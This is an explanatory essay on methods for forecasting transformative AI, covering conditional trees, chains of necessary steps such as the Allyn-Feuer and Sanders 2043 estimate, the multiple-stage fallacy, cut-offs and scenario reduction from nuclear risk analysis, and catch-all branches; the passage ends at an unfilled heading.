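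Small differences between questions could reverse the answers. The collaboration included two questions about "escalating warning shots", a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents. The concerned group's median forecast was about 23% if the incidents did not happen. If they did, it fell to 17% on one question and rose to 37% on the other. Deadly incidents would suggest that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute offered this possible government response as one reason the collaboration's forecast fell while the experts in the conditional-trees study became more worried after a lockout.

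A question's value of information also depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is, and those estimates can be badly wrong. In spring 2023, the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has already solved hundreds of them. A forecaster who wrongly thinks a "yes" answer is very unlikely will tend to undervalue the question and may leave it out of the tree.

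### From conditional pairs to whole trees

Forecasting platforms are an easier source of conditional probabilities. On Metaculus, users can join two questions into a conditional pair. Forecasters then estimate how likely the second question is to resolve as yes if the first resolves as yes, and how likely if the first resolves as no. When the first question resolves, the site annuls the half of the pair whose condition did not come true.

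Together with a forecast for the first question, a pair supplies everything the value-of-information formula needs. It also lets readers check that the forecasts are consistent. If the first question is at 30%, and the pair puts the second at 70% if the first resolves yes and 50% if it resolves no, then the second question should be at 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 56%. A different figure on the site would mean that the forecasts conflict, which can easily happen when different people answer each question. One weakness is that half of each pair is annulled, so a forecaster who is careless about a branch with a 2% chance won't be graded on it 98% of the time.

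A pair covers only one split. Molly Hickman argues for comparing whole trees in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on work with Rajashree Agrawal. Hickman worked on both of the institute's studies and later joined Metaculus. She notes that good forecasters often beat experts who know far more about the subject, and she attributes this to experts being worse at turning what they know into numbers. She wants experts to build their own trees by repeatedly asking themselves why they believe something, and to treat each probability as a parameter of their model of the world.

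Hickman objects to giving everyone the same list of questions, as the adversarial collaboration did, because people differ over which questions are really separate. Someone who thinks competent institutions would handle any crisis well may see two questions about different crises as nearly the same question, while someone else may see no connection between them. She proposes that each person forecast on the other's tree, to show whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each question matters or how the questions are related.

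The two forecasters who both gave transformative AI 64% reached that number differently. The first gave AI a 0.6 probability of beating human researchers, and gave transformative AI 0.8 if that happened and 0.4 if it didn't. The second's corresponding numbers were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The question about human researchers is worth about the same to both, at 13% and 11% of the maximum. But if they swapped their conditional probabilities for transformative AI, the first forecaster's total would drop to 46% and the second's would rise to 76%.

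Hickman also treats inconsistency differently from McCaslin and colleagues, who asked people to revise forecasts that broke the rules of probability. In her example, someone starts with a forecast of 10%, works through a related question and finds that their numbers now imply 13%. She counts the change as a sign that the question was informative. This is reasonable when the person has learned something, but she would also count the question as informative if the change came from an arithmetic mistake.

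There is little evidence yet that comparing trees improves forecasts. Hickman and Agrawal ran a small contest at a forecasting conference in 2023, where half the participants wrote intermediate questions for hard forecasts and the other half rated them without knowing who had written them. On average, the raters found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, more informative than those from people. The contest tested only the writing of single questions, and participants did not exchange trees.

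### Questions that matter only together

A forecaster can rank only the questions that somebody proposes. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. Most interviews followed a path towards disaster, so they produced few questions about how things might go well. The same approach to transformative AI would produce a tree full of breakthroughs, with little detail on futures where AI stalls or spreads slowly. Forecasters could help add that detail by interviewing people who expect a late date and asking them which events would lower their forecast.

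Rating questions one at a time has another weakness, which more varied interviews would not fix. Suppose the best AI methods of the 2030s will need either chip design A or chip design B, and manufacturers must commit to one of them years in advance. The methods are equally likely to need either design, and manufacturers are equally likely to choose either, independently of which one the methods will need. The forecaster gives transformative AI by 2050 a probability of 0.9 if manufacturers choose the design the methods need, and 0.38 if they choose the other.

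The forecast stays at (0.9 + 0.38) ÷ 2 = 0.64 if the forecaster learns only which chips the methods need or only what the factories make. Each question therefore has a value of zero on its own, and a forecaster who ranked them separately would leave both out of the tree. Together they are worth 24% of the maximum, nearly twice as much as the question about AI outperforming researchers.

Conversely, two questions may each score well but give almost the same information, as "Does AI do most AI research by 2032?" and "Do AI companies stop hiring researchers by 2032?" probably would. A forecaster can avoid such duplicates by choosing the first question, then rating the others again as if its answer were known. The forecaster would still miss the chip questions, because neither has any value until the other is in the tree.

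Checking every pair of questions would find those that are informative only in combination, but it would take about 324 hours at a minute per judgement. The 75 interview questions make 2,775 pairs. Each pair needs three probabilities for its four combinations of answers and four forecasts of the final outcome, which adds up to 19,425 judgements. The adversarial collaboration did not ask about combinations. McCaslin and colleagues did, but only for four questions that had already scored well separately.

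Experts can identify some of the combinations themselves. Of the 25 interview questions about alignment, ten joined two themes, usually with an "and". One asked whether, by 2070, spending on computing power would be high while experts agreed that alignment was very difficult and politicians paid too little attention to safety. The concerned experts valued it at 10% of the maximum, their second-highest score. A combined question like this uses only one node, but if the answer is no, the forecaster can't tell from that answer which condition wasn't met.

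## Keeping a single chain of necessary steps

Even twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions need 4,095 probabilities in a full tree. The most drastic way to trim the tree is to keep a single path. The forecaster lists steps that must all succeed before transformative AI arrives, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies these probabilities together. Ten steps then need ten probabilities instead of 1,023, because a failure at any step means transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2050, and the forecaster can ignore the branches after it.

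Written out in full, the probability of the outcome T is

P(T) = P(all steps succeed) × P(T | all steps succeed) + P(T happens although some step fails).

A forecaster who relies on the chain alone sets the second factor to 1 and the last term to 0. This makes the forecast too high if the chain omits a requirement, and too low if transformative AI can arrive without one of the steps.

### Ten steps to 2043

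In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiply ten such probabilities and get 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, Sanders worked at OpenAI, and neither was a sceptic about AI in general.

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and take it to require that the AI be in large-scale use by 2043. They set the cost limit at $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, including computing, any robot body and a share of the training costs. The test is strict enough that an AI that advised governments and wrote bestsellers would fail it if it cost too much to run,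 even though it might well change society as much as the industrial revolution.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
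| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Lowering the cost of running the AI is the step with the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour in bulk. AI that needed as much computing power as a brain would therefore have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, and that cost would have to fall roughly 100,000-fold.

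They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, so most of the saving would have to come from AI that needs far less computing power than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly across ten levels, from less than a 100,000th of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. Combining these levels with five forecasts for chips made a grid of 50 cells, and the cells with costs below $25 had a total probability of 16%. The grid is coarse, and several cells come out at almost exactly $25. Counting those as successes would raise the figure to about 25%.

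Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for chips and power shows how to handle steps that tend to succeed together. They estimated a 51% chance of having enough silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) and a 57% chance of having enough power plants. Multiplying these would give 29%. But if AI turns out to need few wafers, it will also need little power. They therefore estimated the chance of meeting both needs at each of seven levels of demand and averaged the results to get 46%.

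The chain includes a step for learning because people take 20 to 30 years to master complex work, and much of that time goes to trying things in the real world and seeing what happens. Faster computers would not shorten the wait for those results. The robot step requires about 40 million robots a year, each costing at most about $10 per hour of use. The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline.

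The total stays low even when a few steps are made much more likely. Raising the robot and manufacturing steps to 100% and the cost step to 80% still gives only 7%. Extending the deadline to 2100 makes much more difference, giving 41% for the same chain of steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this as evidence that their method does not always produce tiny numbers. They give no figure for 2050, but a straight line between their two forecasts would put it at about 5%.

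### How the inputs had fared by late 2026

Manufacturing is the easiest step to check, and it has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In early 2023, Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $4 billion a quarter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called its growth of about 50% a year "blistering", and at that rate quarterly revenue would have reached about $17 billion by autumn 2026. It reached about $108 billion, based on figures in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026).

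Revenue can also rise through higher prices, so computing power is a better measure. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Fifteen years at that rate would be roughly a millionfold increase, enough to meet a level of need for which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave manufacturers only a 5% chance of making enough wafers. Three years of rapid growth are weak evidence about the next twelve, but 46% now looks low.

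Power is also on track. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI accounting for three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). AI's share of that increase equals the output of about 44 large power plants running constantly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of having 100 such plants for AI by 2043 at 67%.

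None of this changes the total much, because even certainty about chips and power would raise it only to 0.9%. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but that raises the total even less. If the risk is the same every year, getting through the first three and a half years raises the chance of avoiding all three from 60% to 66%.

The first three steps matter far more, but the evidence on them is less direct. AI systems that can already do three-hour software tasks cost far less than $250,000 an hour to use, so at least some skilled work needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. A forecaster who therefore ruled out all but the three lowest of their ten levels would raise the probability of the cost step from 16% to 51%, and the total probability to 1.3%.

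That may be too generous, because software is only one kind of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their doubts about algorithms on driving, walking and radiology, where early successes did not lead quickly to reliable performance in unusual situations. The robot step is also unresolved, since nobody makes close to 40 million capable robots a year.

### When the outcome can happen without a step

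At least two of the ten steps may be unnecessary. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued to Sanders that AI would not need to learn faster than humans, because people learn most physical skills in under ten years and thousands of copies of an AI system can practise at once. Sanders agreed that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but it would become one if AGI arrived in, say, 2038, with only a few years left to train it for every job. The 40% therefore depends on AGI arriving late, which is part of what the chain is meant to establish.

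Robots are necessary only if the outcome includes physical work, which the LEAP panel's definition of AGI leaves out. Dropping the steps for learning and robots raises the 2043 forecast from 0.4% to 1.7%.

Christiano's broader complaint was that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AI needs, and more capable AI can work with clumsier robots. Suppose five independent factors are each as likely to speed AI up as to slow it down, by similar amounts. The chance that they speed it up overall is 50%, but the chance that all five speed it up is only 1 in 32, or 3%. Christiano later accepted that his complaint was unfair to the cost step, where the paper trades algorithms off against hardware, but he still thought it applied to the rest of the chain.

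Sanders replied that the paper uses conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this does not solve the problem, because a war would make AGI harder to build by 2043 without making it impossible. Sanders pointed out that the 70% is the chance that war does not delay AGI past the deadline, rather than the chance of peace. This is a fair answer about war, but it also means that the last five steps all correct for bad luck, while nothing in the chain corrects for good luck.

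Another critic calculated how much such corrections could raise the forecast. If AI is not on course to meet the deadline, three things might still speed it up enough: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, or an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the forecast rises from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including these scenarios was reasonable and would give much higher probabilities.

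This is the most damaging objection to the estimate. To defend 0.4%, a forecaster must assign everything outside the chain a combined probability well below 1%, which is a very confident claim about two decades of technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that if AI is decades behind schedule, luck is unlikely to make up the delay. That would justify a small correction, but probably not one close to zero.

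Separate routes to the same outcome add up quickly. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%. If there are two independent routes with that probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)² = 0.20.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake. A forecaster can make almost any outcome look likely by listing many routes to it. If ten routes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, but if all ten depend on the same breakthrough, it may be close to 10%.

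### Probabilities that are too cautious

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver imagined six stages at which the campaign could fail and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used the forecast as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, his term for listing many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number.

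When multiplying stages gives a bad forecast, the error is usually in the probabilities, because the chain rule is always true. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main criticism, that each probability has to assume every earlier stage went through. If Trump had survived five stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than he looked in August 2015, so 50% was too low for the sixth.

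An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow over the coming decades. Each of ten steps has a 98% chance if progress is fast and a 62% chance if it is slow. The forecaster would give any single step 80%, and multiplying ten of those gives 11%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ = 0.41.

Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the conditional probabilities rise along the chain. The second step should get 84% and the tenth 97%.

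Many people are reluctant to write down a number like 97%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 75%. That would have required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Either number might have sounded overconfident on its own. But someone who refuses to go that high can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages:

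| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. They discuss Silver's forecast and say they avoided his error. They did avoid it in their 46% estimate for chips and power, which they say would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

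Their figure for war is less convincing. A critic noted that if the world has massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan will probably matter less than it did in 2023. Sanders called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on where factories are today. The figure for a depression has a similar weakness because it comes from about 200 years of American history, and an economy close to automating nearly all work might be much more or much less prone to depressions.

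Sanders thought he and Christiano disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI starts doing this early, it will help with algorithms, costs, robots and chips at once, and the steps will be much more closely linked than the paper allows. Sanders expected AI to need nearly transformative abilities before it could have this effect. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic is some evidence against his view, though faster software research does not mean that chip factories will be built faster.

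It is harder to say whether chains usually produce probabilities that are too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that they do, and states 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct. Silver's forecast is only one case, and people remember it because it failed. A chain that correctly gave a low probability to something that never happened would attract much less attention.

### What a chain is good for

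A chain lets people dispute particular numbers. Critics of the 2043 forecast could propose dropping the robot step or doubling the figure for costs, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published a calculator so that anyone could see how much difference such changes made. If they had only said that transformative AGI by 2043 felt very unlikely, the weakness in their estimate for Taiwan would have been much harder to find.

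The exercise can also expose problems with the steps themselves. When Sanders asked Christiano for his own ten probabilities, Christiano said he could not give them because he did not know exactly what the steps meant. For example, how good the robots need to be depends on how capable the AI is. If a careful reader raises this kind of problem, the forecaster should rewrite the steps before adjusting any numbers.

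Chains also help guard against overconfident forecasts. A contest judge who gave transformative AGI a 45% chance and accepted all ten steps as necessary would need the steps to average about 92% each (0.92¹⁰ is roughly 0.45). That judge would have to be very confident about robots, running costs, regulation and Taiwan. Someone who forecasts the whole outcome at once can easily overlook one of these requirements, and people tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is.

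Businesses routinely use the same arithmetic. An online shop can multiply the share of visitors who open a product page by the share of that group who put something in the basket, and then by the share of those shoppers who pay. This works well because the shop has counted how many of the thousands of visitors who reached each stage went on to the next. AI forecasters have no such counts, so they have to imagine the later stages.

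### Testing a chain

A reader can check any forecast of this kind without redoing the research:

- Try to write a believable story in which the outcome happens without one of the steps. If there is one, estimate the probability of all such stories and add it to the total.
- Before judging a late step, describe the world in which the earlier ones have succeeded. For a robot step, this might be a world in 2045 where AI can already do any desk job for $25 an hour and engineers have had its help for years. Then ask how likely the step is in that world.
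- Combine two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. If the new estimate is well above the product of the old ones, the conditional probability was probably too low.
- For every disaster on the list, look for a stroke of luck of about the same size. A chain that includes a depression should come with an estimate for an investment boom.
- Work out where the chain fails first. In the 2043 forecast, 40% of futures fail at algorithms, 36% at learning, 20% at running costs and less than 4% anywhere else. A reader who doubts that slow learning alone would stop AI in more than a third of all futures knows which number to question.
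- Build a second chain for the opposite outcome. "No transformative AI by 2050" also has requirements, such as that no new method makes AI much cheaper to run and that no government pays for a crash programme. If the two chains give 5% and 10%, they leave 85% of the probability unexplained.

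## Dropping unlikely branches and estimating what was left out

A single chain of steps keeps one path and ignores the rest. Forecasters can trim a tree less severely by setting a minimum probability, or cut-off, and dropping every path below it. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which start from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branch on whether each safety system works, until every path ends in a safe plant or a damaged reactor core. According to the practitioner's essay *A Modern Fairy Tale*, nobody can list every combination of failures in the most important cases, so analysts count only the combinations above a chosen probability.

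### Cutting by probability

Suppose the forecaster gives one answer 90% and the other 10% at every node in the tree of twelve yes-or-no questions. Each 10% answer, or "surprise", makes a path nine times less likely because it replaces a 0.9 with a 0.1.

| Surprises on the path | Number of paths | Probability of each | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 3.1% | 37.7% |
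| 2 | 66 | 0.35% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.039% | 8.5% |
| 4 or more | 3,797 | 0.0043% or less | 2.6% |

A cut-off of 0.1% keeps the first three rows. That is 79 of the 4,096 paths, with 88.9% of the probability.

The forecaster can drop unlikely branches while filling in the tree. A path's probability only shrinks as the path gets longer, so once it has fallen to 0.1%, every continuation would be dropped too and the forecaster can stop there. This requires estimating 298 probabilities instead of 4,095, which at a minute each takes about five hours instead of 68.

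The saving depends on how predictable the answers are. If every answer is 50/50, each of the 4,096 paths has a probability of 0.024%, and the same cut-off removes them all. The forecaster would supply 1,023 probabilities and then drop every path at the tenth question. A lower cut-off would not help much. To keep 95% of the probability, the forecaster would have to keep 3,892 paths in the 50/50 tree, compared with 237 in the 90/10 tree.

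Cut-offs tend to be less useful when forecasters have chosen questions by their value of information. Forecasters usually learn more from questions whose answers they can't predict, and cut-offs are least useful for those questions.

### Checking what the cut-off removed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks analysts to set the cut-off relative to the plant's total core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core-damaging accidents a year. The cut-off must be low enough that lowering it further barely changes the total, and it must not eliminate any significant accident sequence. Some new reactor designs have an estimated core damage frequency below one in a million a year, so an absolute cut-off of 0.1% would remove every core-damaging accident from the analysis.

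Analysts who screen out possible fires inside a plant can use two limits, one for each fire and another, at least ten times higher, for all the discarded fires combined. The combined limit stops many small omissions from adding up unnoticed. The analysts also include an estimate of the discarded risk in the plant's total risk.

An AI forecaster can find the discarded probability by subtraction, because the paths of a complete tree add up to 100%. In the 90/10 tree it is 11.1%. It is harder to know how many of the discarded futures contain transformative AI. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it arrives in 60% of futures with up to two surprises and in 90% of futures with more. The full tree would then give 63.3%. A forecaster who sees only the surviving paths can still work out a range, whose lower end assumes that none of the discarded futures contain transformative AI and whose upper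 end assumes that all of them do:

| Cut-off | Paths kept | Probabilities needed | Probability kept | Range for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79 | 298 | 88.9% | 53.3–64.4% |
| 0.01% | 299 | 793 | 97.4% | 61.0–63.6% |
| 0.001% | 794 | 1,585 | 99.6% | 62.9–63.4% |

Scaling up the probabilities of the 79 remaining paths until they total 100% gives an estimate of 60%. This is too low here because it treats the discarded paths as if they were like the ones that were kept. Lowering the cut-off tenfold would reveal the problem but take about eight more hours of work.

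### Futures with several surprises

The 0.1% cut-off removes every future in which three or more of the twelve expected answers turn out wrong. Each of these futures is very unlikely, but together they have about a one in nine chance of happening. The remaining branches cover only fairly unsurprising histories of AI up to 2050.

Overconfidence makes the loss much bigger. If the answers a forecaster rates at 90% are right only 80% of the time, the chance of three or more surprises is 44%, so the forecaster has dropped nearly half of the probability while thinking it was about 11%. Todd's finding that nearly all recent AI forecasts were too slow is a reason to take this risk seriously.

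Surprises can also share a cause. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, mention a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst who gave each system an independent 1% chance of failing would have calculated a one in ten billion chance of losing all five, and might well have dropped that branch. In AI, a much cheaper training method could make forecasts of costs, adoption and regulation wrong at once. Forecasters should therefore raise the probability of later surprises on any branch that already has one before they apply a cut-off.

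The cut-off also distorts the probabilities that remain, because at any given question it deletes 30% of the probability of a surprise but only 9% of the probability of the expected answer. After rescaling, a surprise that had a 10% chance appears to have a 7.8% chance, and two particular surprises that had a 1% chance of happening together appear to have a 0.4% chance.

Nuclear analysts have similar trouble with importance measures, which rank a plant's components by their contribution to the total risk. *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* describes large relative errors in these measures and a way to choose the cut-off that can reduce those errors more than tenfold. A stable total is therefore not enough for an AI forecaster. Someone who wants to know the chance of transformative AI after a war over Taiwan needs an accurate estimate for that branch,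 even if it barely affects the overall figure.

Another method selects paths by what happens on them. In *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework*, Jankovsky, Denman and Aldemir work with event trees that a computer builds by simulating an accident and branching whenever something uncertain happens. Such trees commonly have tens of thousands of end states. In a small demonstration with 120 end states, they kept only the accidents in which the reactor's pressure fell below a set level within an hour. The 24 that remained had a combined probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, given the initial fault, so an ordinary probability cut-off would almost certainly have deleted them. Futures that unlikely make no difference to the probability of transformative AI by 2050, but they might still belong in a tree that a government uses to prepare for disasters.

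### Giving a path's weight to its nearest neighbour

A cut-off throws probability away, whereas scenario reduction moves it to a similar path. The technique comes from stochastic programming, a branch of mathematics that looks for the decision with the best average result over many possible futures. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003) proved that once an analyst has chosen which paths to delete, the new tree stays closest to the old one if each deleted path gives all its probability to the nearest survivor. The distance between the two trees is then the sum, over the deleted paths, of

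probability of the path × distance to its nearest survivor.

To delete a single path, the analyst picks the one for which this product is smallest. In an invented example, the paths differ only in when transformative AI arrives, and the distance between them is the number of years:

| Path | Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Years to nearest path | Cost of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
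| A | 2030 | 30% | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | 2032 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| C | 2041 | 40% | 9 | 3.60 |
| D | 2060 | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |

Scenario reduction removes path B first and adds its 25% to A, raising A to 55%. A probability cut-off would have removed D first, because D is only a fifth as likely as B. Scenario reduction keeps D longer because no other path resembles it.

The second deletion removes D, which now has the lowest cost, and moves its 5% to C. But D was the only path without transformative AI by 2050, so the forecast rises from 95% to 100%. This happens because a distance in years doesn't reflect whether two paths fall on the same side of the deadline. The forecaster can keep the forecast unchanged by moving probability only between paths that end in the same answer.

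Dupačová and colleagues tested the method on a week of electricity demand for a system with 25 thermal power units and seven pumped-storage hydro units. After the first day, demand on each of the remaining six days could be low, medium or high, which made 3⁶ = 729 equally likely scenarios. They measured the error as a percentage of the error from keeping only the best single scenario. Removing half of the scenarios produced an error of about 10%, and keeping only the best ten produced an error of about 48%.

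Building up a new set one scenario at a time gave slightly better results than deleting scenarios from the full set, particularly for small sets. However, building a set of 600 scenarios took more than two hours on the computer used for the comparison, while deletion took eight seconds.

These results don't carry over easily to AI. The electricity scenarios came from a statistical model fitted to a year of demand, so the tree and its probabilities already existed. A forecaster who has to estimate each probability by judgement would do most of the work before applying the method. The method is more useful for condensing thousands of computer-generated futures into a few that people can read.

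It is also hard to judge which AI futures are similar. Electricity demand is a list of hourly figures in the same unit, so a computer can compare two scenarios by subtracting one list from the other. AI futures have no such unit, so a forecaster can't calculate whether a future with a chip shortage in 2029 is closer to one with strict regulation in 2034 or to one with a financial crash. The forecaster could count the questions that two futures answer differently, but this treats every question as equally important. Two futures that differ only over a treaty banning large training runs could have very little in common by 2050.

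A year-by-year comparison may also show almost no resemblance between two branches in which the same events happen in the same order but five years apart. *Pruning of Discrete Dynamic Event Trees* (Martin, Denman and Wheeler, 2016) compares nuclear accidents using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two sequences before comparing them. For AI, this would help with some questions and hurt with others, since a five-year difference can decide whether transformative AI arrives by 2050.

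Henrion and Römisch, in *Problem-based optimal scenario generation and reduction in stochastic programming*, suggest comparing scenarios using only data from the problem at hand. In a forecast, this could mean treating two unfinished paths as close if transformative AI is about equally likely on both. This is probably the best definition of closeness available, but to use it the forecaster must already have a forecast for each path.

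### The car that would not start

Lowering a cut-off restores paths that were dropped from the tree, but not events that were never included in it, which are part of what the NRC calls "completeness uncertainty". A scenario tree covers these events with a catch-all branch, often labelled "other", and the forecaster has to guess its probability.

People are bad at estimating what a tree leaves out, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures each one would cause. One group saw six causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw the same diagram with three of the causes missing. The researchers warned all three groups that the list was probably incomplete.

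| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | First shortened diagram (29 people) | Second shortened diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

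To match the first group's estimates, people who saw the first shortened diagram should have given "all other problems" 47%, which is the first group's 8% plus its figures for the three missing causes. They gave it 14%. People who saw the second shortened diagram should have given it 61% but gave it 23%. In both cases, most of the missing causes' probability went to the causes still shown.

Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience gave the catch-all 22% when they saw the first shortened diagram. Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram, it should have been 44%. A second study, with non-experts, repeated the original finding and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought cars were less likely to fail to start at all. If the same happens with AI, leaving out routes to transformative AI will lower the whole forecast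 and distort the shares of the remaining routes.

The experiment's "correct" figures come from other people's guesses rather than garage records, so they show that the groups were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. Some participants may also have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. That is usually a sensible assumption, but it is less reasonable for forecasters who draw their own trees.

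### Why a longer description seems more likely

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain results like these by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

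s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A forecaster whose support is 6 for "transformative AI by 2050" and 4 for "no transformative AI by 2050" will give transformative AI a 60% chance. If the second description instead reads "AI stalls, spreads slowly, meets strict regulation or fails to arrive for some other reason", thinking of these cases may raise its support to 6. The forecast then falls to 50%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

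Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. Their experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it. When people judged two possibilities, the probabilities added up to 100%, but with more than two, the probabilities people gave the parts separately tended to add up to more than the probability of the whole. A forecaster who estimates ten causes of delay one by one should expect the total to be inflated in the same way.

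In the car study, adding detail to the whole diagram or to some of its branches changed people's answers only slightly, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. In a scenario tree, the number of separate branches a possibility gets therefore matters more than how detailed they are.

Tversky and Koehler also found that the inflation was smaller when people judged frequencies rather than probabilities. This is some reason to ask "in how many of 100 futures?" instead of "how likely?", but it won't solve the problem, because people in the car study judged frequencies and still gave the catch-all far too little.

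### Two successes and twenty failures

The number of branches can influence a forecast before anyone considers the evidence. Forecasters who start by giving each branch the same probability, and then adjust too little, will get different answers depending on how they divide up the possibilities. This is called partition dependence.

In an appendix to their forecast of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a 20-sided die with an unknown weighting. Someone who thinks of two outcomes, a 20 or anything else, might start by giving a 20 a 50% chance. Someone who thinks of the 20 faces would start at 5%, which seems much more sensible.

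Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then list 22 futures, and transformative AGI arrives in two of them. The reasons it doesn't arrive in the other 20 include brittle AI, expensive AI, an invasion of Taiwan, and entertainment so good that people have fewer children and get less done. Giving each future equal probability would make the starting probability of transformative AGI 2/22, or 9%. They point out that a list with 20 successes and two failures would make it 91%.

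A die has a natural partition because its faces are the same shape, but there is no natural way to divide up the future. Three of the 20 failures involve too few chips and two involve pandemics, and another author might have combined each group into one. The two successes could just as easily be split into four each, according to whether an American company, a Chinese company, a government or an open-source project got there first. The starting probability of success would then be 8/28, or 29%.

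Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use their list of 22 futures to argue that 0.4% is not necessarily a more extreme forecast than 20% or 50%. This is a fair warning against treating 50% as neutral. They also say that many more paths fail to reach transformative AGI than reach it, and that this makes a low probability likely. That doesn't follow, because the number of paths depends on how finely someone describes them. The list therefore doesn't support their ten-step estimate, which has to be justified by the evidence for each step.

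### Setting the catch-all branch

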